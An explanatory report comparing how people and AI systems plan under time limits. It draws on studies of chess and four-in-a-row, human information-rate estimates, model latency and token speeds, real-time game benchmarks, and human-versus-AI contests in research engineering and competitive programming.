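The researchers first tested the model on 40 people who played each other without a time limit. It predicted 41% of the moves that they had not used to fit it. With 20 empty squares, a random guess would be right 5% of the time. They also compared it with 22 alternative models and found that it needed the pattern counts, the search and the lapses of attention to predict people's choices. In another test, 30 observers watched clips of games and tried to tell whether people or the model had played them. The observers were right only 55% of the time.

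A model could predict moves well without working the way people do, so the researchers also tested it on response times and eye movements. They added a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change, and used the resulting search to predict how long each person would take. The correlation between predicted and actual times averaged 0.35. They then tracked the eyes of ten players and compared the squares they looked at with the squares the model's search visited, and this correlation averaged 0.54. Both correlations are moderate, but the researchers had fitted the model's settings only to people's moves. The results are therefore good evidence that people search through possible futures, though not necessarily by exactly this method.

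### What practice changed

Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Between the first and last sessions, they improved by about 90 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A player with that advantage would score about 63% against their earlier self. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players' value estimates became slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about seven points. These three changes leave about 15 points unexplained. The figures for planning and attention each have a standard error of more than ten points, so the study doesn't show which mattered more.

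Planning depth rose by about one move over the five sessions. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time does not explain the increase. Depth and attention improved similarly among 1,000 people who played the game on a phone app. Those players' value estimates also improved, perhaps because they started out worse than the laboratory group's.

Chess researchers have long debated whether experts are better because they recognise more patterns or because they search further ahead. In a memory test, van Opheusden and colleagues showed people a position for ten seconds and asked them to rebuild it. People who had completed the five sessions rebuilt the patterns that matter in the game better than newcomers did. The researchers suggest that seeing these patterns clearly lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time, and so plan further ahead.

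### What extra time changed

In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move, and the limit varied from game to game. Anyone who exceeded it lost the game, which happened in only 33 of 1,766 games. The computer opponents had the same limits but chose each move in a fraction of a second, so longer limits did not make them stronger.

People planned about 0.6 moves further ahead with 20 seconds than with five, but they did not play better. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest this is because people overlooked patterns more often at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of searching further. This explanation is tentative, since they used the same moves to estimate both how often people overlooked patterns and how far ahead they planned, and they don't say why people with more time would be less attentive. The experiment could also have missed a small improvement,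 because its margin of error includes a gain of up to about 17 Elo points between the shortest and longest limits.

The researchers estimated that people typically plan four to six moves ahead, but they caution against taking this literally. Earlier studies and players' own accounts gave lower numbers. The model's random errors add up along a line of play, so it plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely. It also often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, which people tend not to do. When the researchers added the rule that ends such searches early, the estimated depth fell. Experts still planned further than novices, so the study is better evidence for that difference than for any particular number of moves.

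### When more thought is worth the time

A player with a limited clock has to decide which moves deserve thought. The *value of computation* is how much better the chosen action becomes because of further thought:

value of computation = U(move chosen after thought) − U(move chosen before thought).

Suppose a player is considering two moves. U is the chance of winning after a move, according to a full analysis. Both moves must be evaluated with the same analysis.

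| Move | Chance of winning, first impression | Chance of winning, full analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Capture a pawn | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Offer to trade queens | 0.55 | 0.50 |

A player who moves at once captures the pawn, and one who thinks it through offers the trade. After full analysis, the estimates are 0.50 for the trade and 0.35 for the capture, so the value of computation is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. If we used the player's first estimate of the capture instead, we would get 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, which wrongly implies that thinking did harm when it only corrected an overestimate. If the full analysis had confirmed that the capture was best, the value would be zero, however much the estimates had changed.

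Players can't know the value of further thinking before they do it, but they can often guess it. Thinking could easily change the choice when two moves look about equally good and their consequences are unclear, but it will probably only confirm the choice when one move is clearly ahead. Researchers call the average of this value over the possible outcomes the *expected* value of computation.

### Thinking time in online chess

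Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether people think longer when thinking is more useful. They analysed 12.49 million games from Lichess, leaving out the opening moves because players often memorise them. They used the move that the chess program Stockfish chose after looking one step ahead to represent a move made without thought. They used a Stockfish search to a depth of 15 steps to find the best move and evaluate both moves.

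In one chess position, a shallow search selects capturing a pawn with the queen, which lets the opponent sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. A deeper search selects offering a trade of queens, which prevents the attack.

In all 11 of the site's standard time settings, players thought longer when the value of computation was higher. As the value rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the starting time in both cases. The expected value of computation predicted thinking time even better than the actual value. When thinking would only have confirmed their first choice, players still took longer if the expected value was high, which is sensible because they could not have known the result in advance.

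Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to the value of thinking, but Russek and colleagues describe the difference as modest. The overall relationship was also fairly weak, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 within a single game, so most of the variation in thinking time must have other causes.

Players also need to consider how much using time reduces their chance of winning. The researchers measured this by calculating how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Using time reduced the chance of winning more when little time remained, and the reduction grew faster than the time spent. The researchers then calculated the longest time worth spending for each possible improvement from thinking. These times resembled the players' own. Both were longer in slower games and rose by smaller and smaller amounts as the value of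 thinking increased. But players adjusted less to the time left on their clocks than they should have according to the calculation.

The study cannot show why players slowed down where they did. Complicated positions might slow people down for other reasons and also happen to be the ones where more thought helps. Russek and colleagues claim only that players spend their time roughly as if they had estimated the value of computation, not that they calculate it.

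### Who gains from extra time

Russek and colleagues compared many different positions. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) instead compared moves from the same position in games with different amounts of time. It used two positions that often came up in Lichess games, with more than 12,000 moves for each. The value of computation was zero in one position and about 0.15 in the other. The games started with between one and 15 minutes on each player's clock.

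Players took longer in slower games, especially in the position where thinking could improve their move. In that position, they also chose better moves when they had more time, though the improvement soon levelled off. In the other position, extra time made no difference to move quality.

The researchers then compared weaker players with stronger ones. Where thinking was valuable, the weaker players chose much better moves as the games got slower. The stronger players improved too, but they had less to gain because they already chose quite good moves in the fastest games, and they needed less time to find them. This fits the findings about fire commanders and four-in-a-row players, since experience seems to let people see quickly what a novice has to work out.

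The evidence comes from just two positions, a limitation that Kuperwajs and colleagues acknowledge. Players also choose how fast a game to play, so those who choose one-minute games may differ from those who choose ten-minute games in other ways that affect their moves.

The result may still help explain why extra time did not improve play in four-in-a-row. That experiment measured performance over whole games, and in many positions a player's first choice may already be the best. Gains in the few positions where more thought helps would then be hard to detect.

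### Reaction time and deliberate choice

Even a decision that needs no planning takes some time. Someone told to press a button when a light comes on typically takes about a quarter of a second. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, the brain needs up to a tenth of a second just to process a complex image.

People take longer to react when they must choose between responses. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, so each doubling of the options adds about the same delay. This suggests measuring choices in *bits*. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing among four takes two bits and choosing among eight takes three. People manage about five bits a second in such experiments, so each doubling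 adds about a fifth of a second.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected similar measurements for many activities and concluded that people operate at about 10 bits a second. For example, an expert typist copies text at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that this means the typist could type any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

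| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Playing the strategy game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded (record attempt) | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
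| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Several of these figures come from champions, so most people are slower. The New York Times (2024) reported that the average typist types 51 words a minute, or about four bits a second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) measured something closer to deliberate choice by varying how uncertain a task was and how briefly people saw it. It estimated a capacity of three to four bits a second.

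### Objections to the estimate of 10 bits

The rate depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech but 13 for its words. In remarks summarised by Case Western Reserve University (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but argues that the rate could be much higher if unconscious processes such as walking were included.

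In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) makes a similar point about solving a Rubik's Cube. The estimate counts the solver's decision about which face to turn, but not the many small finger adjustments that carry it out. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from physical actions, so they do not show whether people form plans internally at a faster rate.

In reply to other objections, Zheng and Meister point out that people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze and remember little of the rest, though they may feel that they take in a whole scene at a glance. They also argue that moving the body cannot be the main limit, since people are about equally slow when they only have to look and remember. Blindfold cube solvers, for example, spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it.

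For planning, the estimate is a better guide to how quickly people can make choices than to how well they choose. If all 35 legal moves in a chess position were equally likely, picking one would require about five bits of information. That would take half a second at 10 bits a second, or about a second and a half at the rate Wu and colleagues measured. Players in one-minute games took little more than two seconds a move, so this limit may matter there. In ten-minute games they averaged more than ten seconds a move, so they must have spent most of that time on something other than picking the final move. This may be partly because even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, as Zheng and Meister note.

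## How fast AI systems decide when the world does not wait

Chess players use up clock time while they think, but the pieces stay where they are. In many other games, the position changes while the player thinks. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model playing Snake that identified a left turn as safe and gave the command 824 milliseconds later. The snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so by then it had moved down a row, and the turn led it into a fatal decoy.

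### Where the time goes

A language model's latency has four main parts:

latency = time to read the input + tokens × time per token + time for tools + time to act.

The model has to read its whole prompt before it can produce anything, and GPT-5.6 and Claude models accept prompts of up to about a million tokens, according to Epoch AI. The model then writes its reasoning and its answer. If it calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program, it waits for the result. Finally, the action itself takes time. A mouse click is almost instant, but a game may accept moves only at fixed moments, and a robot arm has to move into position. Pan and colleagues therefore measure the time until the model responds separately from the time until its action takes effect.

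Suppose an agent reads for 2 seconds, writes 8,000 reasoning tokens, and runs a program for 5 seconds before clicking a button. At 100 tokens a second, the reasoning takes 80 seconds and the whole decision takes 87. At 1,000 tokens a second, the reasoning takes 8 seconds and the whole decision takes 15. Generating tokens ten times as fast makes this agent less than six times as fast.

Published speeds usually cover only one of the four parts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measures output speed from the moment the first text arrives, so users can still wait a long time for a model with a high output speed to start responding. Developers can also save time outside the model. OpenAI updated the harness that operates a computer when it released GPT-6 Astra, and says the new model and harness together complete tasks on the web benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as before.

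### How fast models generate tokens

The largest models usually generate about 40 to 60 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 39 tokens a second one time and 54 another. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at 62.

Special hardware can make the same model much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service for selected customers that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. The same chips run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that this is 23 times the median speed among the model's providers, which implies a median of about 43. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a smaller coding model that exceeds 1,000 tokens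 a second.

| System | Tokens per second | Time for 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (slower measurement) | 39 | 3 minutes 25 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 11 seconds |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 8 seconds |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | under 8 seconds |

Customers pay extra for speed where it is available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has a fast mode that runs at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price.

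Reasoning less can cut a model's latency about a hundredfold, while the fastest hardware cuts it fourteenfold or twentyfold. In the slower of the two measurements, Astra took 267 seconds to begin its final answer, long enough to write about 10,400 tokens at that speed. At its low reasoning setting, it began after 2.46 seconds. But a model that reasons less may choose worse actions.

### Controllers that act in milliseconds

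Some AI systems skip written reasoning and react faster than any person. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel introduced Swift, which flies racing drones. It won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and set the fastest time. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert pilots took an average of 220. Its one disadvantage was its camera, which took 30 images a second while the pilots' cameras took 120.

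Fast reactions can make it hard to tell whether a system also plans well. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II ten games to none in matches announced in January 2019. On average, it acted 350 milliseconds after an observation and made fewer actions per minute than the professionals. But players objected that it could act in very fast, precise bursts and see all the visible parts of the map at once. DeepMind then made AlphaStar look through a movable camera, as people do, and limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Under these limits, it still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server, which is good evidence that it didn't win through speed alone.

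These systems can act quickly because the slow part, training, happens in advance. Swift practised in a simulator, and AlphaStar's networks each played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft before the 2019 matches. The networks learned from this practice to produce an action in one pass, much as the chess transformer learned from the results of Stockfish's searches.

The training that makes these systems fast also limits them to the task they trained for. Swift needed its surroundings to look as they had in training, and a change in lighting could make it fail. Human pilots could keep flying after a crash if the drone still worked, but Swift had never practised recovering from one. AlphaStar needed a separate network for each of the game's three playable races. In a new situation, either system would still respond in a fraction of a second, but with an action suited to a different situation.

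Newer *decision models* are designed to combine fast responses with broader knowledge. They take a description of a situation and a list of options, then give each option a probability in a single pass without writing any text. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such models with 20 language models. Jev, a commercial decision model, typically answered in 321 milliseconds and was right on 72.6% of questions that did not involve operating as an agent. Claude Opus 5.5, at its lowest reasoning setting, was right on 81.1% but took 2.3 seconds. The accuracy gap was wider in forecasting, where the best decision model scored 48.3% and Opus scored 61.6%.

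A decision model can choose well at a single step and still fail at a task with many steps. The decision models Jev and Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and the small language model Qwen3.5-9B each chose correctly at 67.8% of steps taken from recorded tasks. When they had to carry out whole tasks themselves, Jev succeeded 17.4% of the time, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B 26.5% and Qwen3.5-9B 5.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate because a wrong choice changes every later state.

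The clearest comparison is between two ways of using the same model, GPT-6 Luna. The model took about 1.3 seconds to write out its probabilities and completed 22.9% of the whole tasks. When OpenAI's decision service used it to give probabilities directly, the response time fell to 0.14 seconds and the success rate fell to 16.9%. Reasoning was switched off in both cases, so the test doesn't measure how much reasoning would have helped.

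### What happens when a game keeps running

ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player, but several newer tests do not. Pan and colleagues gave models the same games both with the clock paused and with it running. Their benchmark has 180 tasks in six kinds of game, including Snake, Tetris and a Mario game. Models receive the state as text, and the game keeps using a model's previous command until the model sends a new one. A score of 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as eating 85 pieces of food in Snake.

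Pausing the games reversed the ranking of the two main models. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, averaged 43.9 across the six games when they were paused, and Jev averaged 28.3. With the clock running, GPT-6.1-sol fell to 1.5 and Jev to 13.5. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol typically took 14 seconds to respond, during which the snake moved 21 times.

Speed alone was not enough either. The fastest decision model responded in a quarter of a second and scored 7.4, while the best, StartLux 27B, took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.6. None of the models in this test had to interpret images, which would have added errors and delay.

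In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested models that had to work from screenshots. They had AI agents write 100 small games, check that each had a solution, and make a second version of each that needed no quick reactions. In one game, the player enters a code by clicking keys that drift around the screen. A slow model may choose the right key but click where it used to be.

GPT-6 Astra, set to reason at length, passed 66% of the game versions that needed no quick reactions but only 9% of the live ones. Aggarwal and Welleck then slowed the live games without changing anything else. Astra passed 17% at a quarter of the normal speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 57% at a sixty-fourth. It passed 75% when the games paused for each decision, so most of its failures in the live games came from delay.

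More reasoning helped Astra only when it had time to reason. In paused games, the extra reasoning raised its pass rate from 58% to 75%. In live games, its pass rate was 8% with little reasoning and almost the same with a lot.

These figures give a rough idea of what faster hardware could do. Slowing a game sixteenfold has much the same effect as making every part of the model's response sixteen times as fast. The fastest hardware speeds up generation by a similar factor, so it might move Astra a good part of the way from 9% to 48%, but probably not all the way, because it speeds up the other parts of latency less.

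Delay does not always lower a model's score. *OmniGameArena* (2026) paused each game while the model responded, then ran the game for the same length of time before applying the model's action. GPT-5.5 did worse under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed about the same, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 improved. The effect of a delay depends on how quickly a good action goes out of date.

### Letting slow reasoning guide fast action

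An AI system can plan ahead and still act in time by running two models at once. Wen and colleagues used such a system, AgileThinker, in Freeway, Snake and Overcooked, the three games in their Real-Time Reasoning Gym. One model plans by reasoning without interruption about a saved state of the game. Near the end of each game step, a faster model reads the latest state and whatever the planning model has written so far, then chooses a move.

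In one game of Snake, the fast model on its own went for the nearest food and trapped itself within three moves. The planning model had identified the trap but was still reasoning about an old position. In the combined agent, the fast model read this unfinished reasoning and headed for safer food.

The table compares the combined agent's average scores with those of the reactive and planning agents. The first two columns show easy and hard games that advance every 8,000 tokens. The other two show medium-difficulty games that advance every 32,000 and every 4,000 tokens.

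| Agent | Easy | Hard | Slow clock | Fast clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.89 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Planning | – | – | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Combined | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The fast model needs enough time to use the plan. With only 500 tokens per step, it scored poorly. It did best with about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, roughly as many as it would have used without a limit.

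The combined agent also outscored the reactive agent when Wen and colleagues replaced the token count with a real clock, by 0.88 to 0.24 in Freeway, 0.45 to 0.37 in Snake and 0.89 to 0.57 in Overcooked. But each game step lasted six minutes, so the test doesn't show that the method works at the pace of an ordinary video game. Schneider and colleagues tried the method at 50 to 400 tokens per step, using a small model they had trained on Frogger and Snake. It averaged only 18% of the available reward on new tasks, though they had trained the model only in games that paused.

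A model can also write a program to react on its behalf. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code, its pass rate in the live games rose from 9% to 31%. In the keyboard game, it wrote a script that found each moving key in a screenshot and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Astra reasoned while writing the script, which then ran without waiting for the model. This works only if the model can determine in advance what the script should look for. Wen and colleagues found that code from R1, an older model, helped in Freeway but did worse than direct planning in the other two games.

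Pan and colleagues instead moved the slow reasoning to the time between games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved positions in paused games, and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow. One instruction was to keep an escape route in Snake rather than chase food into a dead end. The researchers kept only the new instructions that raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks.

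After two rounds, Jev's average score in live games rose from 13.5 to 24.2, close to the 28.3 it had scored in paused games without instructions. The practice was necessary, because instructions based only on studying failures did not help. The same instructions raised the score of another decision model, StartLux 4B, from 12.2 to 25.1. But Pan and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each kind of game and did not test them on new kinds. The method also needs situations that a teacher can replay, and many real situations cannot be replayed.

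### Choosing how long to think

In all these methods, people decide in advance how to divide the time between thinking and acting. A better planner would decide for itself, because whether thinking is worth the time depends on the situation. Suppose a frog has a 60% chance of crossing a road safely if it moves now, and 90% if it first works out where the cars are going. On the pavement, where waiting is safe, it should think first. In the road, if a car has a 50% chance of hitting it while it thinks, thinking lowers its chance of crossing safely from 60% to 45%.

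Schneider and colleagues used three techniques to train their model to make this choice. First, the games kept running during training, so the model lost reward when it thought for too long. Second, each new state of the game was added to the model's text while it was still reasoning, so it could revise its decision. Third, the games became faster as training went on. For a final setting of 50 tokens per game step, the researchers started at 1,600 and shortened the step by about a fifth after every 40 rounds of training.

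The full method beat the best agent without such training by an average of 33% of the available reward on familiar kinds of task and 55% on new ones. In Snake at 50 tokens per step, a model trained in paused games earned 2% of the reward on familiar tasks. Training in games that kept running raised this to 55%, adding new states during reasoning raised it to 60%, and gradually speeding up the games raised it to 85%.

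The next table shows why the model did better. It covers a new Frogger task in which the frog has to cross the road and return. One version of the model had a fixed limit on its reasoning, so it always acted in time.

| Version | Won at 400 tokens per step | Won at 50 | Lost at 50 by a bad move | Lost at 50 by acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in paused games | 49.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
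| Fixed limit on reasoning | 97.2% | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| All three techniques | 94.6% | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The fixed limit worked slightly better when time was plentiful, but it led to many bad moves when time was short. The model with all three techniques sometimes acted too late, but made far fewer bad moves. This suggests it learned to spend longer on the decisions that needed it. The evidence comes from one small 4-billion-parameter model in simple games. The gradual increase in speed also requires control over the clock, which no one has in the physical world.

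Models without such training handle short limits badly. When Wen and colleagues cut R1 off at the time limit, it scored 0.01 because it had usually not chosen a move by then. The reactive agent scored 0.39. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. One open model, DiffusionGemma, answered 69.7% of questions correctly without reasoning but only 56.3% with a limit of 128 reasoning tokens. Larger limits improved the accuracy of all four models they tested this way.

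Longer reasoning can also make a model more overconfident. With up to 2,048 reasoning tokens, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%. A model that uses its confidence to decide when to stop reasoning could therefore stop too early. None of these studies measured whether models reason longer when the value of computation is higher, as Russek and colleagues did for chess players.

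### Bostrom's faster mind

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a mind that can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom imagines this mind watching a teacup fall. A fall of one metre takes just under half a second, which would feel to that mind like an hour and a quarter.

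Astra writes 39 tokens a second, about ten times as fast as people speak, but it may take minutes to make a decision that a person makes in seconds because it writes so much more before deciding. Current models therefore don't work like sped-up human minds. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge raised a related doubt about speed when he asked whether a dog's mind running very fast would ever arrive at a human insight.

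Aggarwal and Welleck's slowed games are a small test of Bostrom's idea. Slowing a game to a sixty-fourth of its normal speed is much like running Astra 64 times as fast. This raised Astra's pass rate from 9% to 57%. But Astra still failed a quarter of the games when it had unlimited time to decide, so no increase in speed would have been enough for those.

Outside games, many steps take the same time however fast the planner thinks. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

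1 / (1 − f + f/k).

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 14 times as fast | Thinking 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 10 |
| 99% | 12 | 99 |
| 100% | 14 | 10,000 |

A mathematical proof is close to the bottom row, since it needs little besides thought. The van driver at the closed bridge is far above the top row, because a driver who thought 10,000 times as fast would choose the detour at once but still need 25 minutes to drive it.

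Bostrom accepts that the physical world would seem slow to a mind much faster than ours, and he expects such a mind to prefer working with digital objects. Even messages would seem slow, because light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the world. To a mind running a million times as fast as ours, that would feel like 19 hours, about as long as the journey takes by plane.

Experiments are harder to speed up. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning, and it expects its Ultrafast service to allow several rounds in a working day. That is plausible if the model's work takes up most of the night. But a faster model can't shorten a training run that needs eight hours of computing, only the time before and after it.

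A fast thinker could reduce the number of experiments instead. Suppose one of 1,000 parts in a machine is faulty and each test takes a day. Testing the parts one by one takes about 500 days on average, while a planner who can test half of the remaining parts together needs only ten days. The thinker could also run tests at the same time or replace some with simulations. But a simulation is only as accurate as the world model behind it, which someone has to check against real observations. Outcomes that depend on chance, like the lever's, would still take many trials to learn.

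Other people also add delays. OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast to investigate system failures, but they remain responsible for judging and deploying the fix, so the system isn't repaired until they have done both. An opponent can cause even longer delays. The convoy's planner learns where the raider waited only when a convoy makes the trip, which happens once a week.

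## People and AI systems given the same task and time

Swift and the champion pilots flew the same course at the same time, so it was easy to see who was faster. Plans are harder to compare because they differ in quality as well as in the time they take to make. People and AI systems also rarely start with the same information or divide their time the same way.

### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose a delivery company gives a dispatcher and an AI system an hour each to plan tomorrow's routes. If only the AI system has the traffic records and its plan is better, that may just show that traffic records are useful. If a programmer spent last week converting the company's address book into a form the system can read, the system effectively had more than an hour. If the system finishes in a minute, its speed is of little use until somebody checks that vans can follow the routes.

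The number of attempts also affects the comparison. A planner that finds a good solution in 30% of its attempts has a 94% chance of finding at least one in eight attempts. Eight copies of a model can make those attempts in the hour that one person needs for a single attempt. This is an advantage if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. But it comes from doing eight times as much work, so it doesn't show that the model plans better.

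The result can also depend on which people are tested. In *FM-Bench* (2026), six people played a 20-year management game that was new to all of them. Four failed before the end, and the other two scored about 75 and 60. Claude Fable 5 scored 16 points more than the better of the two, which shows that it beats beginners. *FM-Bench* also reports that people were better than models at revising a failing policy partway through.

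### Research problems since RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering, with the same computers and scoring. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when each side had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours.

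The experts, however, made attempts of eight hours each, and METR added up the time over several attempts and kept the best result. The human score at 32 hours is therefore the best of four attempts. The agents could write and test a solution within minutes, while the experts probably needed much of the first two hours to understand the problem. But the agents gained less from additional time than the experts did.

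Those agents used models from 2024. *OWE-Bench* (2026) ran six newer models on 26 engineering tasks, with time limits ranging from 1/128 of the full allowance to all of it. Every model's score rose each time the limit doubled. The last doubling added 11.1 points for Claude Fable 5.2, 10.0 for Claude Opus 5.5, 5.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 4.0 for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures don't show how people would have done with the same limits.

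Under the shorter time limits, the typical GPT run spent 93% to 99% of its time waiting for the model to respond. The typical Claude run spent 32% to 73% of its time this way and more on other work, such as running programs. Hardware that runs the models faster would therefore help the GPT models more.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the closest recent successor to RE-Bench, tests how well a researcher chooses experiments. It tested 24 experts and 20 models on eight problems in AI research. In each attempt, the expert or model described experiments in words, and the same coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor or 120 hours by the clock, whichever came first. This arrangement removes most of the advantage a model would get from writing code faster.

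Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing experts and AI models needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1's was about 1.7, but its range extended below 1, so it may not have been better than the experts.

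The comparison was demanding for the model, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best expert attempt at each problem with a model's typical result over six attempts. They also paid the experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. On average, an expert's attempt cost $9,123, presumably mostly salary, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282.

The multiplier counts only hours on the graphics processor, and a model could spend any amount of the 120 hours thinking between experiments. The result therefore shows that Opus 5.5 chose its experiments well, but not that it thought faster. A planner that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and recent models have become better at such predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score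 and the smallest error that random variation allows.

The best experts still had a clear strength in handling random variation. They began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method, which is often unavailable in real research. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems this could be chance. The experts had worked with the scoring method, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

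Agents also don't always use the time they have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They stopped with hours left and more than half their budget for model use unspent, although they could see how much remained and their papers did not meet their own standard. These agents needed better judgement of when further work was worthwhile, and a longer limit would not have helped them.

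### Contests with human time limits

Programming and mathematics contests have strict time limits, objective scoring and some of the best human competitors. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in July that a Gemini model had scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. In 2024 the company's systems needed two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language.

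At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students shared one computer and had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI, quoted by VentureBeat, said the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and its ninth answer was correct on the hardest one. Gemini solved ten problems in a combined 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have placed it second among the university teams. The combined time is longer than the contest because ICPC adds up the time from the start of the contest to each solution.

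People still won some contests against AI systems in 2025. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's system by about 9.5% in the heuristic division of that year's AtCoder World Tour Finals, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Contestants spent ten hours improving a program for a problem with no perfect solution, and Dębiak described himself afterwards as "barely alive".

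That changed in 2026, when OpenAI's system won the heuristic division. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports Psyho's estimate that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score. The system also won the algorithm division, where it solved all five problems within seven hours and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best person.

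| Contest | Time | AI system | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI, second | First, by about 9.5% |
| ICPC world finals, 2025 | 5 hours | OpenAI, 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 4 hours | Sakana AI, first | Second |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | 2 days | OpenAI, first | Second |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 7 hours | OpenAI, 8,300 points | 4,300 points |

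An OpenAI system also made use of the long time limit in the 2026 algorithm final. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system hadn't solved the two hardest problems after two hours and several attempts. It solved one after about three hours and the other later. In tests on earlier contests, it had usually finished everything within an hour.

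The rules made conditions similar for people and AI systems in some ways. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) required contestants to wait at least five minutes between submissions, which limited how much they could learn from the scoring system by trial and error. It also tested the final programs on new inputs. No one could submit between ten at night and eight in the morning, though only the people needed to sleep.

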